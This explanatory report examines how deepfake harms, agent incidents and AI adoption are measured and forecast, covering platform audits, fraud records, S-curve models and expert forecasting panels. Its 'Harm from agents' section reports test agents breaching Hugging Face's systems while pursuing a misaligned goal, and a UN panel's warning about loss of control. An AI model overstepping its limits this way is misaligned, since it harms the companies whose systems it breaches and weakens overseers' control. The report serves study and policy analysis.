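The UK government's wording about the 8 million figure became firmer over about a year. In early 2025, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* described it as "projected" for the year ahead. On 5 February 2026, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* presented it as an estimate of what people had shared. Two weeks later, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* stated it as fact. None of the three documents explains how anyone arrived at the number or mentions a check on the projection after 2025 ended.

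The 2023 figure is also uncertain. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), which tests deepfake detectors, repeats the figure of 500,000 as an estimate for social media sites. TRT World's *AI and deepfakes* (2024) gives at least 95,820 deepfake videos for the same year, less than a fifth as many. Both could be right if most of the 500,000 were images or audio.

Even if both totals were correct, they would imply much slower growth than 900%:

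growth factor per year = (8,000,000 ÷ 500,000)^(1/2) = 16^(1/2) = 4

A fourfold rise each year is growth of 300%. Annual growth of 900% would be a tenfold rise each year, which would have produced 50 million deepfakes in 2025. In a list of statistics, the marketing company Spiralytics attributes the 900% to the accounting firm KPMG as a separate claim about deepfake videos, so somebody may have attached that rate to the government's totals by mistake. Spiralytics also gives the two totals with "annual growth nearing 1,500%", but 1,500% is the rise over the whole two years.

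The error has a large effect on forecasts. Starting from 8 million deepfakes in 2025, fourfold growth a year would give 512 million in 2028, and tenfold growth would give 8 billion. By 2031, the tenfold rate would give 8 trillion, or roughly a thousand per person.

### How many videos AI makes

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measured from the feed* that text-to-video services will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion clips in 2026. For 54 days they recorded every video on Sora's public feed, 3.3 million in all, a rate of 22 million a year. They also followed a public counter on the website of another service, HeyGen, which rose at a rate of 111 million a year.

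The rest of the estimate comes from totals that six providers have published. xAI's Grok Imagine alone accounts for 3.8 billion clips. The researchers directly measured only about 2% of their lower estimate, and the companies' figures cover different periods.

Most of these clips are presumably jokes, advertisements and experiments, and many may never be shared. But if 1% showed a real person doing something they never did, that would be 62 million video deepfakes in a year, nearly eight times the government's figure for deepfakes of every kind. Coignion and colleagues didn't sort the clips by content, so the true share could be well above or below 1%.

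### What people see on the platforms

Audits of social media platforms come closer to measuring exposure. For *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners sampled posts on public-interest topics in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. They took 500 posts per platform in each country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be chosen. Professional fact-checkers then identified the false or misleading ones.

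The first two columns of figures below come from Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. The last column is the product of those two.

| Platform | Misleading posts | Share of those with AI images or video | AI-generated misleading posts, as a share of all posts sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% | 2.3% |
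| Facebook | 15% | 7% | 1.1% |
| X | 11% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | None found | None found |

These rates apply to topics such as health and the war in Ukraine, so someone who watches only cooking videos would see a different mix. More than half of the AI-generated misinformation on both TikTok and YouTube was about health. Some videos impersonated real doctors, and others featured fictional ones. Over 83% of the AI-generated posts carried no label.

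A newer audit found more deepfakes, but used a wider definition. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. They searched for 15 words related to risks to society, such as "flood" and "war", and five related to AI, then examined 500 of the posts by hand. Of the 400 found with the risk words, 43 (11%) were deepfakes, and only 14 of those carried a platform's AI label.

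Rijsbosch and colleagues followed the European Commission's guidelines, under which a realistic video of an invented flood can be a deepfake even if it shows no real person. Science Feedback counted AI content only in posts that its fact-checkers judged misleading. The difference between 11% and 6% is therefore not evidence of growth between 2025 and 2026. The 11% is probably too low for the posts in the sample, because the researchers counted only posts with clear visible signs of AI generation. Five posts in which they found no such signs carried a platform's AI label.

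Neither audit can show what share of all uploads is fake, because searches and recommendations favour popular posts. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had a median of 160,000 views. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) report in *TubeStats and TokStats* that a YouTube video with 150 views has more views than about two thirds of the videos on the site. They call the lack of platform totals a "denominator problem", and address it by trying huge numbers of random video addresses until they find some that exist. Researchers could estimate the share of uploads that are deepfakes by checking such a random sample, though most videos in the sample would have almost no audience.

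Some much higher figures come from narrower samples. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* puts AI "slop", or low-quality generated video, at 59% of what TikTok shows a new account. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* explains that this figure is based on only the first 500 videos, before TikTok had learned the user's tastes. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* that their results for TikTok and Instagram cover a few days, three countries and a few hashtags, and that other search criteria would give different numbers.

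### Fraud

The voice technology company Resemble AI compiles a record of deepfake incidents from news reports. Khalil reports that the company verified 1,567 incidents in 2025, with more than $1.28 billion in documented fraud losses. More than 80% of the incidents had no disclosed loss.

Khalil advises against using any average loss per deepfake, because a few large cases can dominate the total. Dividing the total loss by all the incidents gives about $817,000, while dividing it by only those with a disclosed loss gives over $4 million. Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics* cites a third average of just over $280,000, from the email security company IRONSCALES.

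The $1.28 billion also includes money that criminals would have stolen without AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is a deepfake and what are the different types* (2024) describes a Chinese case in which a victim handed over $600,000 during what seemed to be a video call with a friend. The face swap was probably essential to that theft. Whether AI was essential is harder to judge when a fake investment advertisement uses a celebrity's face, since some victims would have believed a written endorsement.

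The voice security company Pindrop monitored more than 1.2 billion calls and found that deepfake activity rose by 680% in 2024, while fraud attempts rose by only 26%. Deepfakes must therefore have started from a low base, replaced some older methods, or both. To the extent that they replaced older methods, the number of deepfake calls overstates how much additional fraud AI caused.

Victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. A father who sent money after a call from his "daughter" knows how much he lost but can only guess whether the voice was a clone or a human impersonator's. Listeners in the experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid usually mistook a clone for the original speaker. Police and consumer-agency records that rely on the victim's account will therefore miss some clones and count some human impersonations as clones.

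Surveys are also unreliable when respondents can't tell whether something was made with AI. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* reports on a survey by the security company Malwarebytes of 1,500 adults in the United States and four European countries. Half said they had encountered an AI-driven scam in the past year. But 85% also said they could no longer tell real from AI-generated content, so many of those who reported a scam can't have known whether it used AI. The question covered encounters, including fake reviews and scam messages, rather than losses.

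Companies that check identities can examine the files themselves. The identity company Entrust found deepfakes in one in five biometric fraud attempts, meaning attempts to cheat a check of someone's face or other physical features. This is a share of fraud attempts, not of all customers. If ten out of every 1,000 checks were biometric fraud attempts, for example, only two of the 1,000 would involve a deepfake. Entrust and Pindrop both sell protection against this kind of fraud, and neither company's figure shows how many attempts succeeded.

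### Sexual deepfakes

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, considers intimate images made without consent one of the most common kinds of deepfake shared online, according to Biometric Update's *UK faces down threat of deepfakes that demean, defraud, disinform*. The article also cites the campaign group My Image, My Choice, which counted over 276,000 such videos on the most popular deepfake sites, with more than 4.2 billion views. The group said people had posted more of these videos in 2023 than in all other years combined. That implies at least 138,000 in 2023, which is more than TRT World's figure for all deepfake videos, so at least one of the counts must have left out many videos.

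Public websites hold only some of the deepfakes people make. MediaWell's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* summarises a University of Oxford study that found nearly 35,000 downloadable tools for making deepfake images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and the tools mainly targeted women. The downloads show that tools for this kind of abuse are widely available, but they don't measure the number of victims, since one person may try a dozen tools and another may make thousands of images with one.

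In Resemble AI's record for the first half of 2026, 137 of 821 attacks (about one in six) involved sexual images of adults or children. The true share is probably higher, because a company that loses millions may have to disclose the loss, while many victims of sexual deepfakes stay anonymous or never report the abuse. Resemble AI documented at least 15,736 victims across all types of attack, which Khalil calls a conservative number for the same reason.

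Police who find images of child abuse need to know which are AI-generated, because a real photograph may lead them to a child who is still in danger. In its first case study, the UK government noted that officers can face up to a million images of child abuse on one seized phone. A police count of AI-generated images therefore depends partly on how many images officers have had time to examine and how good their tools are.

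### False footage in elections and wars

Election campaigns saw fake audio before video generators became good. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recounts that a clip faking the voice of Michal Šimečka, leader of a liberal party, circulated on social media two days before Slovakia's 2023 election. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote in the state's primary, according to Michigan Public (2024).

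In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues collected 231 deepfakes from social media between May and December 2024, around the American presidential election. The collection can be used to study when deepfakes appear and how people respond, but it can't show what share of political content was fake or whether the deepfakes changed anyone's vote.

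Most false footage can be made without AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* cites records from the 2024 American election in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or a false caption, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were over 20 times as common.

Data from X show a similar pattern over a longer period. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used Community Notes, which X's users write to correct posts they consider misleading. They sorted 86,131 notes about videos, written up to January 2026, with keywords and an AI model:

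- 75.6% concerned real footage with a misleading caption.
- 12.8% concerned AI-generated video.
- 9.3% concerned edited video.

Miscaptioned footage remains very common, probably because someone who wants a picture of a bombed street can still find one from another war in a few minutes. But the AI-generated share is growing, and the number of notes about AI video jumped after the releases of Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. AI-generated videos' share of the most popular posts was 1.25 times their share of all posts in the set. Chrysidis and colleagues had to exclude posts that X or their authors had deleted, which may have removed some of the worst fakes.

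In wartime, false footage circulates alongside real recordings that people refuse to believe. WITNESS received several suspicious clips from the 2025 war between Iran and Israel. Wojciak and anlen also describe a recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales that people suspected was AI-generated. A native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm it was genuine. Wojciak and anlen write that false accusations of AI use are rising faster than AI manipulation itself. They base this on cases that journalists and fact-checkers chose to send them, but it is plausible because dismissing a real video takes little effort.

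### Harm from agents

Mistakes by agents in ordinary use are much harder to count than deepfakes. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a scientific panel appointed by the UN General Assembly warned that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. The panel also warned that evidence of violations was accumulating, but its warning didn't include a rate.

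Many mistakes by agents would leave no record that mentions an agent. If a shopping agent orders the wrong size, the shop records a return. If a coding agent deletes a file, the programmer may simply restore it. An unauthorised payment may look to a bank like any other disputed charge. The people affected may not know they dealt with an agent, since most of the products in the *2025 AI Agent Index* don't disclose by default that they are AI.

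Judging from Anthropic's logs of Claude Code, users interrupted to correct the agent, or to supply missing technical context, in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. This rate is a poor guide to how often agents do harm, because some of these interruptions weren't the agent's fault and the logs don't capture errors that users didn't notice.

The most serious recorded incident happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announced a brief on the incident. The brief found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present together in a real system. The panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control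 of more capable agents, but it didn't predict a severe loss of control.

One such event shows that a breach is possible. Estimating the chance of another would require knowing how many similar evaluations companies had run without a breach, and how many breaches or near misses they hadn't disclosed.

### Why incident records are a poor measure of growth

Incident records are good evidence that a harm is possible, and they often show how it happens and who suffers it. For example, planners can learn from the New Hampshire calls that a cloned voice can reach thousands of voters in the days before an election, whether or not such calls are becoming more common.

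Growth is a different matter, because the size of a record depends on several things besides the number of incidents:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that someone recognises as AI × share of those that someone reports × share of those that fit the record's definition

If voice-clone frauds quadrupled while better clones reduced the share that victims recognise from 60% to 15%, the number of recorded incidents would stay the same. Publicity could raise that number by prompting more people to report frauds that were already common.

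Growth rates for deepfakes differ enormously, partly for these reasons:

| Measure | Source | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake activity in monitored calls | Pindrop | 680% in 2024 |
| Estimated deepfakes shared | UK government | 300% a year from 2023 to 2025 |
| Attempts to pass identity checks with deepfaked selfies | Entrust | 58% in 2025 |
| Incidents in news reports | Resemble AI | About 5% from 2025 to 2026, if the second half of 2026 matches the first |

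The last row doesn't show that deepfake crime has levelled off, because Resemble AI's total depends on what journalists choose to cover. Spiralytics reports that 81% of the incidents in the 2025 data appeared in only one outlet each. If editors came to regard deepfake fraud as routine, most such incidents could go unrecorded while the frauds continued. Resemble AI also counted "incidents" in 2025 and "attacks" in 2026, and may not group related events the same way under both terms.

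Press coverage can also make the numbers look larger. Resemble AI gives a "potential reach" of 292.8 billion for the first half of 2026, about 36 times the world's population. This figure is the sum of the possible audiences of the outlets and accounts that carried each report, so it doesn't measure how many people saw or believed a deepfake.

The number of posts labeled as AI can rise because detection improves, even if the amount of AI content stays the same. In the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, the share of YouTube videos with an AI label rose sharply for uploads from the third quarter of 2026, after YouTube introduced a new detection system in May.

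Repeating the same audit with the same definition would measure growth better. Science Feedback has done this twice for overall misinformation, and the misinformation rate on TikTok rose from about 20% to 25%. It first measured AI-generated content in October 2025, so its next audit will give the first comparable growth rate. Continuing the series to 2028 will depend partly on platforms sharing data. When Science Feedback used European law to request random samples of public posts, only LinkedIn supplied one.

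## Growth curves and the forces that speed or slow adoption

The US Census Bureau asked American firms the same question about AI every two weeks from November 2025 to early October 2026, which makes its survey one of the best sources for a growth rate. To project that growth to 2028 or 2031, forecasters have to assume a shape for the curve, usually an S-curve.

### The S-curve and a worked example

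The most common S-curve is the logistic:

share using AI = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

Here t is the date in years, L is the ceiling where growth stops, and k is the speed of growth. The midpoint, m, is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling and is rising fastest. Growth is proportional to both the share already using AI and the room left below the ceiling. The reasoning is that new users learn from existing ones, while fewer non-users remain over time. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4 ÷ k years.

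The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in the survey period ending 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the one ending 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's copy of the Census series. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, also gives 17.3% for the earlier period.

This calculation assumes a ceiling of 100%. The odds of using AI (users divided by non-users) rose from 17.3 ÷ 82.7 = 0.209 to 24.6 ÷ 75.4 = 0.326, an increase of 56% in 322 days. On a logistic curve the odds grow by a constant factor, here about 1.66 a year, so k is the natural logarithm of 1.66, or 0.50. At the end of 2028, 2.24 years after the second reading, the odds would be 0.326 × 1.66^2.24, or about 1, so about half of firms would use AI. The table repeats the calculation for a ceiling of 50%.

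| | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (k) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Midpoint | December 2028 | October 2026 |
| End of 2026 | 27% | 27% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 35% |
| End of 2028 | 50% | 41% |
| End of 2031 | 82% | 49% |

The data so far can't show which ceiling is right. Both curves pass through the same two readings, and they differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in mid-April 2026, about halfway between those readings. The survey is much noisier than that, and its national rate fell by 1.4 points between two rounds in early 2026. The curves don't differ by 3 points until the end of 2027.

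The speed is uncertain too. Fitting the 100% curve to all 24 surveys in the period gives 49% at the end of 2028, almost the same as the two-point calculation. But growth was faster after the winter, and a curve starting from early February's 17.5% reaches 59% by the same date.

The true ceiling should be well above 50%. A ceiling as low as 50% is conceivable, since Goldschlag notes that 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots in 2021, sixty years after the first industrial robot, but AI is much cheaper than a robot and increasingly comes inside software that firms already have. Surveys may understate the ceiling because some owners may not realise that they are using AI and will answer no.

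The ceiling could also move. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single fixed curve underestimates technologies that keep gaining new abilities. It instead uses three overlapping curves, one for older machine learning, one for generative AI and agents, and one for largely autonomous systems. Their ceilings of 4, 3.5 and 2.5 points add up to 10 on its scale of how far a firm has transformed itself. This approach seems better suited to forecasting how intensively firms use AI than what share of them use it, since that share can't exceed 100%. It also requires forecasters to estimate more parameters.

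Curves for agents involve even more guesswork. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, project agent adoption in five American technology regions, with assumed ceilings of 78% to 92%. They take their lower bound for the annual growth rate, 0.25, from McKinsey and their upper bound, about 2.1, from Gartner. Adoption would take nearly 18 years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling at the lower rate, and about two years at the higher one. The values they chose put adoption in the San Francisco Bay Area at roughly 84% by the end of 2026. That looks far too high, given that the AI Index reports that agent deployment was in single-digit percentages across nearly all business functions.

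### Why speed matters for displaced workers

Governments would need to know how fast AI will be adopted even if they knew how widely it would eventually be used. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models two transitions that eventually automate the same amount of work. One takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption, and the other takes 4.4 years. Displaced workers need retraining, but instructors and course places are limited. If workers arrive faster than the system can train them, the queue grows and each worker is less likely to finish soon. Those who do finish enter new jobs in a wave, which temporarily lowers wages in those jobs. Some workers give up and leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability insurance.

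In the slow transition, displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year. The peak is proportional to the speed of the transition, so it reaches about 8.7% in the fast one. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force rises from 8% in the slow transition to 26% in the fast one. For the faster transition's benefits to outweigh its harms, AI would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2% at full adoption, or by 12% if time outside work is given no value.

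In the model, firms may also automate too early. A worker displaced at the peak lengthens the queue for everyone else, which costs the others about 1.3 years of average earnings in total, and the employer has no reason to consider that cost. More retraining places usually help, but if places are extremely scarce, many workers leave even in the slow transition, so speeding it up does less additional damage.

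Levy Yeyati chose the 8% to match data on displaced workers, while the model produces the 26%, which depends on how much retraining capacity it assumes. On the Census curve with a 100% ceiling, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 8.7 years, which is between the lengths of the two transitions. But a firm can use AI without displacing anyone, and only about 2% of American firms had replaced tasks with AI at the start of 2026.

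### Electricity, computers and the internet

AI has spread faster than earlier technologies on most measures. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, farm households got electricity more than 30 years after cities did. The first mass-market personal computer came out in 1981, and it took 20 years for most American homes to have one. The internet took about five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two.

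The most careful comparison of generative AI with the personal computer is in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). Its survey copied the wording of a government survey that asked American workers in 1984 whether they used a computer for their job. The paper dates each technology from its first mass-market product. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC, 25% of workers used computers for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT, 27% used generative AI.

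Bick and colleagues first concluded that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, and faster than both the PC and the internet once home use was included. The later journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised the estimate of overall use in late 2024 from nearly 40% to 45%, and concluded that AI had spread faster than the PC at work as well. Dating AI's launch to the language models of 2020 would remove most of its lead at work.

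Growth rates avoid this problem because calculating them doesn't require a launch date. The table below gives the results of fitting a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling to five series. The three historical series come from Goldschlag.

| Series | Change | Speed (k) | Years from 10% to 90% at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity's share of US factory horsepower | 9% to 53%, 1909–1929 | 0.12 | 36 |
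| US workers who use a computer at work | 24.6% to 49.8%, 1984–1997 | 0.09 | 51 |
| US adults who use social media | 5% to 40%, 2005–2010 | 0.51 | 9 |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | 33% to 41%, Aug 2024–Nov 2025 | 0.28 | 16 |
| US firms that use AI in any function | 17.3% to 24.6%, Nov 2025–Oct 2026 | 0.50 | 9 |

AI use among workers has grown about three times as fast as computer use did. This is probably the fairest comparison in the table, since both series count workers and are based on much the same question. AI use among firms has grown about as fast as social media use did, and social media, like AI, reached people through devices they already owned.

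Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to cost. A computer was expensive, and the internet required a modem and a contract with a provider. ChatGPT is free or cheap and takes no technical skill to use. This may also be why individuals have adopted AI faster than firms have officially. Bick and colleagues quote the head of the cloud storage company Box, who recalls that in the early 2010s frustrated employees signed up for Box in a web browser and brought it into their companies, often without involving the IT department.

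The electricity series measures something harder to change, the share of mechanical power that came from electricity. Installing one electric lamp in a factory wouldn't have affected it. Owners first had to install separate motors in place of a central engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. They could then rearrange the factory floor to suit the work. Goldschlag cites research showing that electric motors took 45 years from their first factory use to reach 78% of capacity.

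The closest equivalent for AI is the share of working time that involves it, which Bick and colleagues put at between 1% and 5% in late 2024. On that measure, AI was further behind than electricity was in 1909. Use has remained wide but light since then. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI, whether for work or personal purposes. Nearly 90% of those users used it every week, but only a quarter of them, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, used it every day. The fast growth of the past two years is therefore good evidence that people will try new AI tools quickly, but much weaker evidence that firms will reorganise around them by 2031.

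### Booms and busts

A logistic curve never falls, but real markets do. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, add investment to the S-curve and find conditions in which growth turns into repeated booms and busts. An AI winter is a period when money and interest drain out of the field, as they did after the boom of the 1980s. For a single technology, the model has three equations:

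change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand ÷ u) − α × supply × demand

change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

On its own, demand grows along an S-curve towards the ceiling u. Supply meets some of this demand, and the resulting sales attract more investment, which later adds more supply. If investment responds strongly to sales (a high α), companies keep expanding after they have met most of the demand. Sales then drop, investment falls, supply shrinks, and unmet demand builds up again.

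The full model links ten technologies, each connected to five others on average. Growth in one raises the ceilings of its neighbours at a rate σ. When σ is low, demand overshoots and then settles. When σ is five times higher, demand booms and busts irregularly, and the swings tend to get larger until demand collapses to zero. Two runs that start almost identically soon look completely different, so nobody could predict the date of a crash in such a market, even with the right equations.

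Roman and Bertolotti chose their parameters to illustrate these patterns and did not fit them to AI. They point to a resemblance with trading in NFTs, digital ownership tokens that boomed in 2021, but don't claim that an AI bust is inevitable. NFTs are a poor guide to AI adoption because most buyers hoped to resell them, whereas a programmer uses a coding agent to get work done. A total collapse in demand for AI seems very unlikely. Internet use kept growing after technology shares crashed in 2000, and AI use could do the same if investors lost confidence. A bust would more plausibly lead AI companies to raise prices, discontinue products and delay new models, which would reduce how intensively AI is used before it reduced the share of firms using it.

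### The dispute over pace

The sharpest disagreement about 2028 concerns the delay between a new capability and its effects on the economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think institutions can reform such bottlenecks, and ask whether drug testing could become faster.

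AI can be important under this position. "AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

On the other side, Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sums up a view common among people who work on AI safety. They expect AI to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years. Progress would then speed up dramatically and soon produce systems far more capable than any person. Those systems would transform the world very shortly afterwards. The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the research group AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compare the scenario with their own view and explain why a middle ground is hard to find.

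One argument for a short delay is that AI can do much of the work of adopting it. An agent that controls an ordinary web browser doesn't need a special connection to each program. Where a connection is needed, a coding agent can write it, and such agents already help write most new tool servers. New companies also have no old procedures to change. In JPMorganChase's records, small firms founded in 2025 started paying for AI much sooner than older ones had.

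Adoption involves a lot of waiting as well as work, which limits how much AI can speed it up. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to introduce a scheduling agent, with 6 months for software and 18 for contracts, staff training and safety approval. If AI did the software part ten times faster, the project would still take 18.6 months. To halve the total, AI would have to shorten the other steps too, and some of them depend on committees that meet once a quarter.

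Existing data on organisations mostly support the slower view. About nine in ten of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on employment or productivity in three years. In late 2025, firms in every sector of the Census survey expected their AI use to rise by less than ten percentage points over the next six months, according to Goldschlag. Nationally, the expected rise was about 4 points, and the actual rise by mid-May was 3.3. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis similarly found that firms' expectations were much too high in 2023 but close to the outcome by late 2025, TechInformed reports. Firms that predict their own adoption this accurately are probably following budgets and plans, which a better model doesn't quickly change.

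The main evidence for faster adoption is how quickly AI capabilities are improving. In late 2026, the length of task that agents can complete was doubling about every 110 days, and no earlier office technology improved nearly as fast. However, Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their own tests, frontier agents wrote AI research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. This result is directly relevant to the claim that AI will automate AI research, but it comes from only one round of tests, which they plan to repeat with better models.

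The two views lead to different expectations for the end of 2028:

| Measure | If organisations set the pace | If AI shortens the delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | People still direct most open-ended research | AI does most of the work of building new AI |
| Share of US firms using AI | Close to the 41% to 50% on the curves above, or lower | Well above 50% |
| Intensity of use | Most workers use AI lightly, programmers heavily | Heavy daily use in many occupations |
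| Agents | Mostly under supervision outside software | Many work unsupervised for days |

Neither side has published these exact figures for the Census measure, but they follow from each side's argument. The share of firms using AI is the least useful test because a firm can adopt AI without changing much. Daily use and unsupervised work would distinguish between the two views sooner.

Both views could also be right in different sectors. Software companies can check an agent's work automatically and need nobody's permission to use it, so the delay there may already be only weeks. In hospitals and banks, where the slow steps are legal and organisational, Kapoor and colleagues' view looks more convincing for 2028. By 2031, faster AI research could make a larger difference, since organisations would have had three more years to respond.

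### Prices, computing power and withheld models

Both views assume that companies can supply enough AI. Bengio and colleagues consider three paths plausible for AI capabilities through 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at recent rates, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research.

Falling prices encourage use, but the price per token can be a misleading measure of cost. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per token fell by about a fifth in four weeks in autumn 2026, though this may be because some firms switched to cheaper models. An agent that plans, acts and checks its work can also use many more tokens than a chatbot that answers once, which may cancel the saving.

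A firm cares more about the price of a finished task, which depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. In the Remote Labor Index, the test of AI on freelance projects, an acceptable result could cost a client about $950, although the average project was worth only $600. If the success rate doubled and the budget per attempt stayed the same, the cost would fall to about $475, and using the agent could start to save money. A modest gain in reliability can therefore reduce the cost of a finished task as much as halving the price of each attempt.

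Computing power depends on both chips and electricity, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, but a new data centre also needs a grid connection, which can take several years. A shortage of chips or electricity would probably slow the spread of autonomous agents and synthetic video well before it slowed growth in the share of firms using AI. A shop that asks a chatbot for one advertisement every two weeks counts as a user in the Census survey and needs almost no computing power. Agents that run for hours need far more, as do video generators such as Sora, which OpenAI has closed.

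Developers can also limit supply on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company with stronger doubts could delay a release or keep the model for its own staff. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for managing such risks, but most of these commitments are voluntary.

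The effect of withholding new models depends on how long it lasts and how many companies do it. If task horizons double every 110 days and every leading developer holds its new models back for two months, the best public agent's horizon will be about a third shorter than it would have been. A year's delay would make it about 90% shorter. If only one company held back, most customers could switch to a competitor or to an open-weight model. Ordinary chatbot use would hardly change in either case, since many people use only a fraction of what current models can do.

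A developer can still use a model it withholds from release to speed up its own research. Its internal models could then become much more advanced than anything on sale, as those who expect rapid progress predict, while the surveys showed only gradual growth in adoption. If the developer later released such a model, other firms would face a sudden jump in capability with little time to prepare.

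## Forecasts by experts and forecasters, and their record

The data on AI adoption fit several growth curves about equally well, so planners also ask people who follow the field closely. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same experts about AI roughly once a month since June 2025, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Some of their answers can now be scored. The experts badly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. They also underestimated the use of AI at work, but by less, and that error may have come from an outdated starting figure in the survey.

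### Who is on the panel

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

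About 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part, and recommendations from other panelists brought in more. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for these differences and find that the results hardly change. But weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, and people who agree to write about AI every month may well find it more important than their colleagues do.

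Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus accuracy prizes based on scoring rules that reward honest answers. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who believes an event has a 30% chance gets the best expected score by answering 30%.

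Data specified in advance will settle most questions, with a group of outside experts as a fallback. For others, the institute will ask the panel itself at the end of the period. A few questions, such as how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of electricity, are too subjective to settle.

### From individual answers to a median

When the answer is a quantity, each expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the lowest number, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one, and a 75% chance of falling below the highest. "The median expert predicts 18%" means that half of the experts gave a middle number of 18% or less.

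Murphy and colleagues publish three different ranges around that median. For the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, they are:

| What the range describes | Range |
|---|---|
| The middle half of the experts' middle numbers | 9% to 30% |
| The median lower number and the median upper number | 9% to 28% |
| The middle half of all the experts' forecasts, pooled into one distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% |

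The first range measures how much the experts disagree, and the second how unsure a typical expert is. The pooled range combines the two:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' forecasts

On this question, 53% of the variance comes from individual uncertainty and 47% from disagreement among the experts, so settling every disagreement would still leave about half the variance. The pooled range covers only the middle half of the distribution, so by the experts' own estimates the outcome has an even chance of falling outside it. A planner who uses the 18% estimate should also plan for 7% and 35%.

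### What the panel expects

The panel's forecast of work hours is its most useful one on deployment, because it covers how much workers use AI. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market that quotes the survey, experts forecast that AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The table compares the 2030 figure with other forecasts for the period.

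| Measure | Starting value | Expert median | Other groups' medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 4.1% in late 2024 | 18% | Public 10% |
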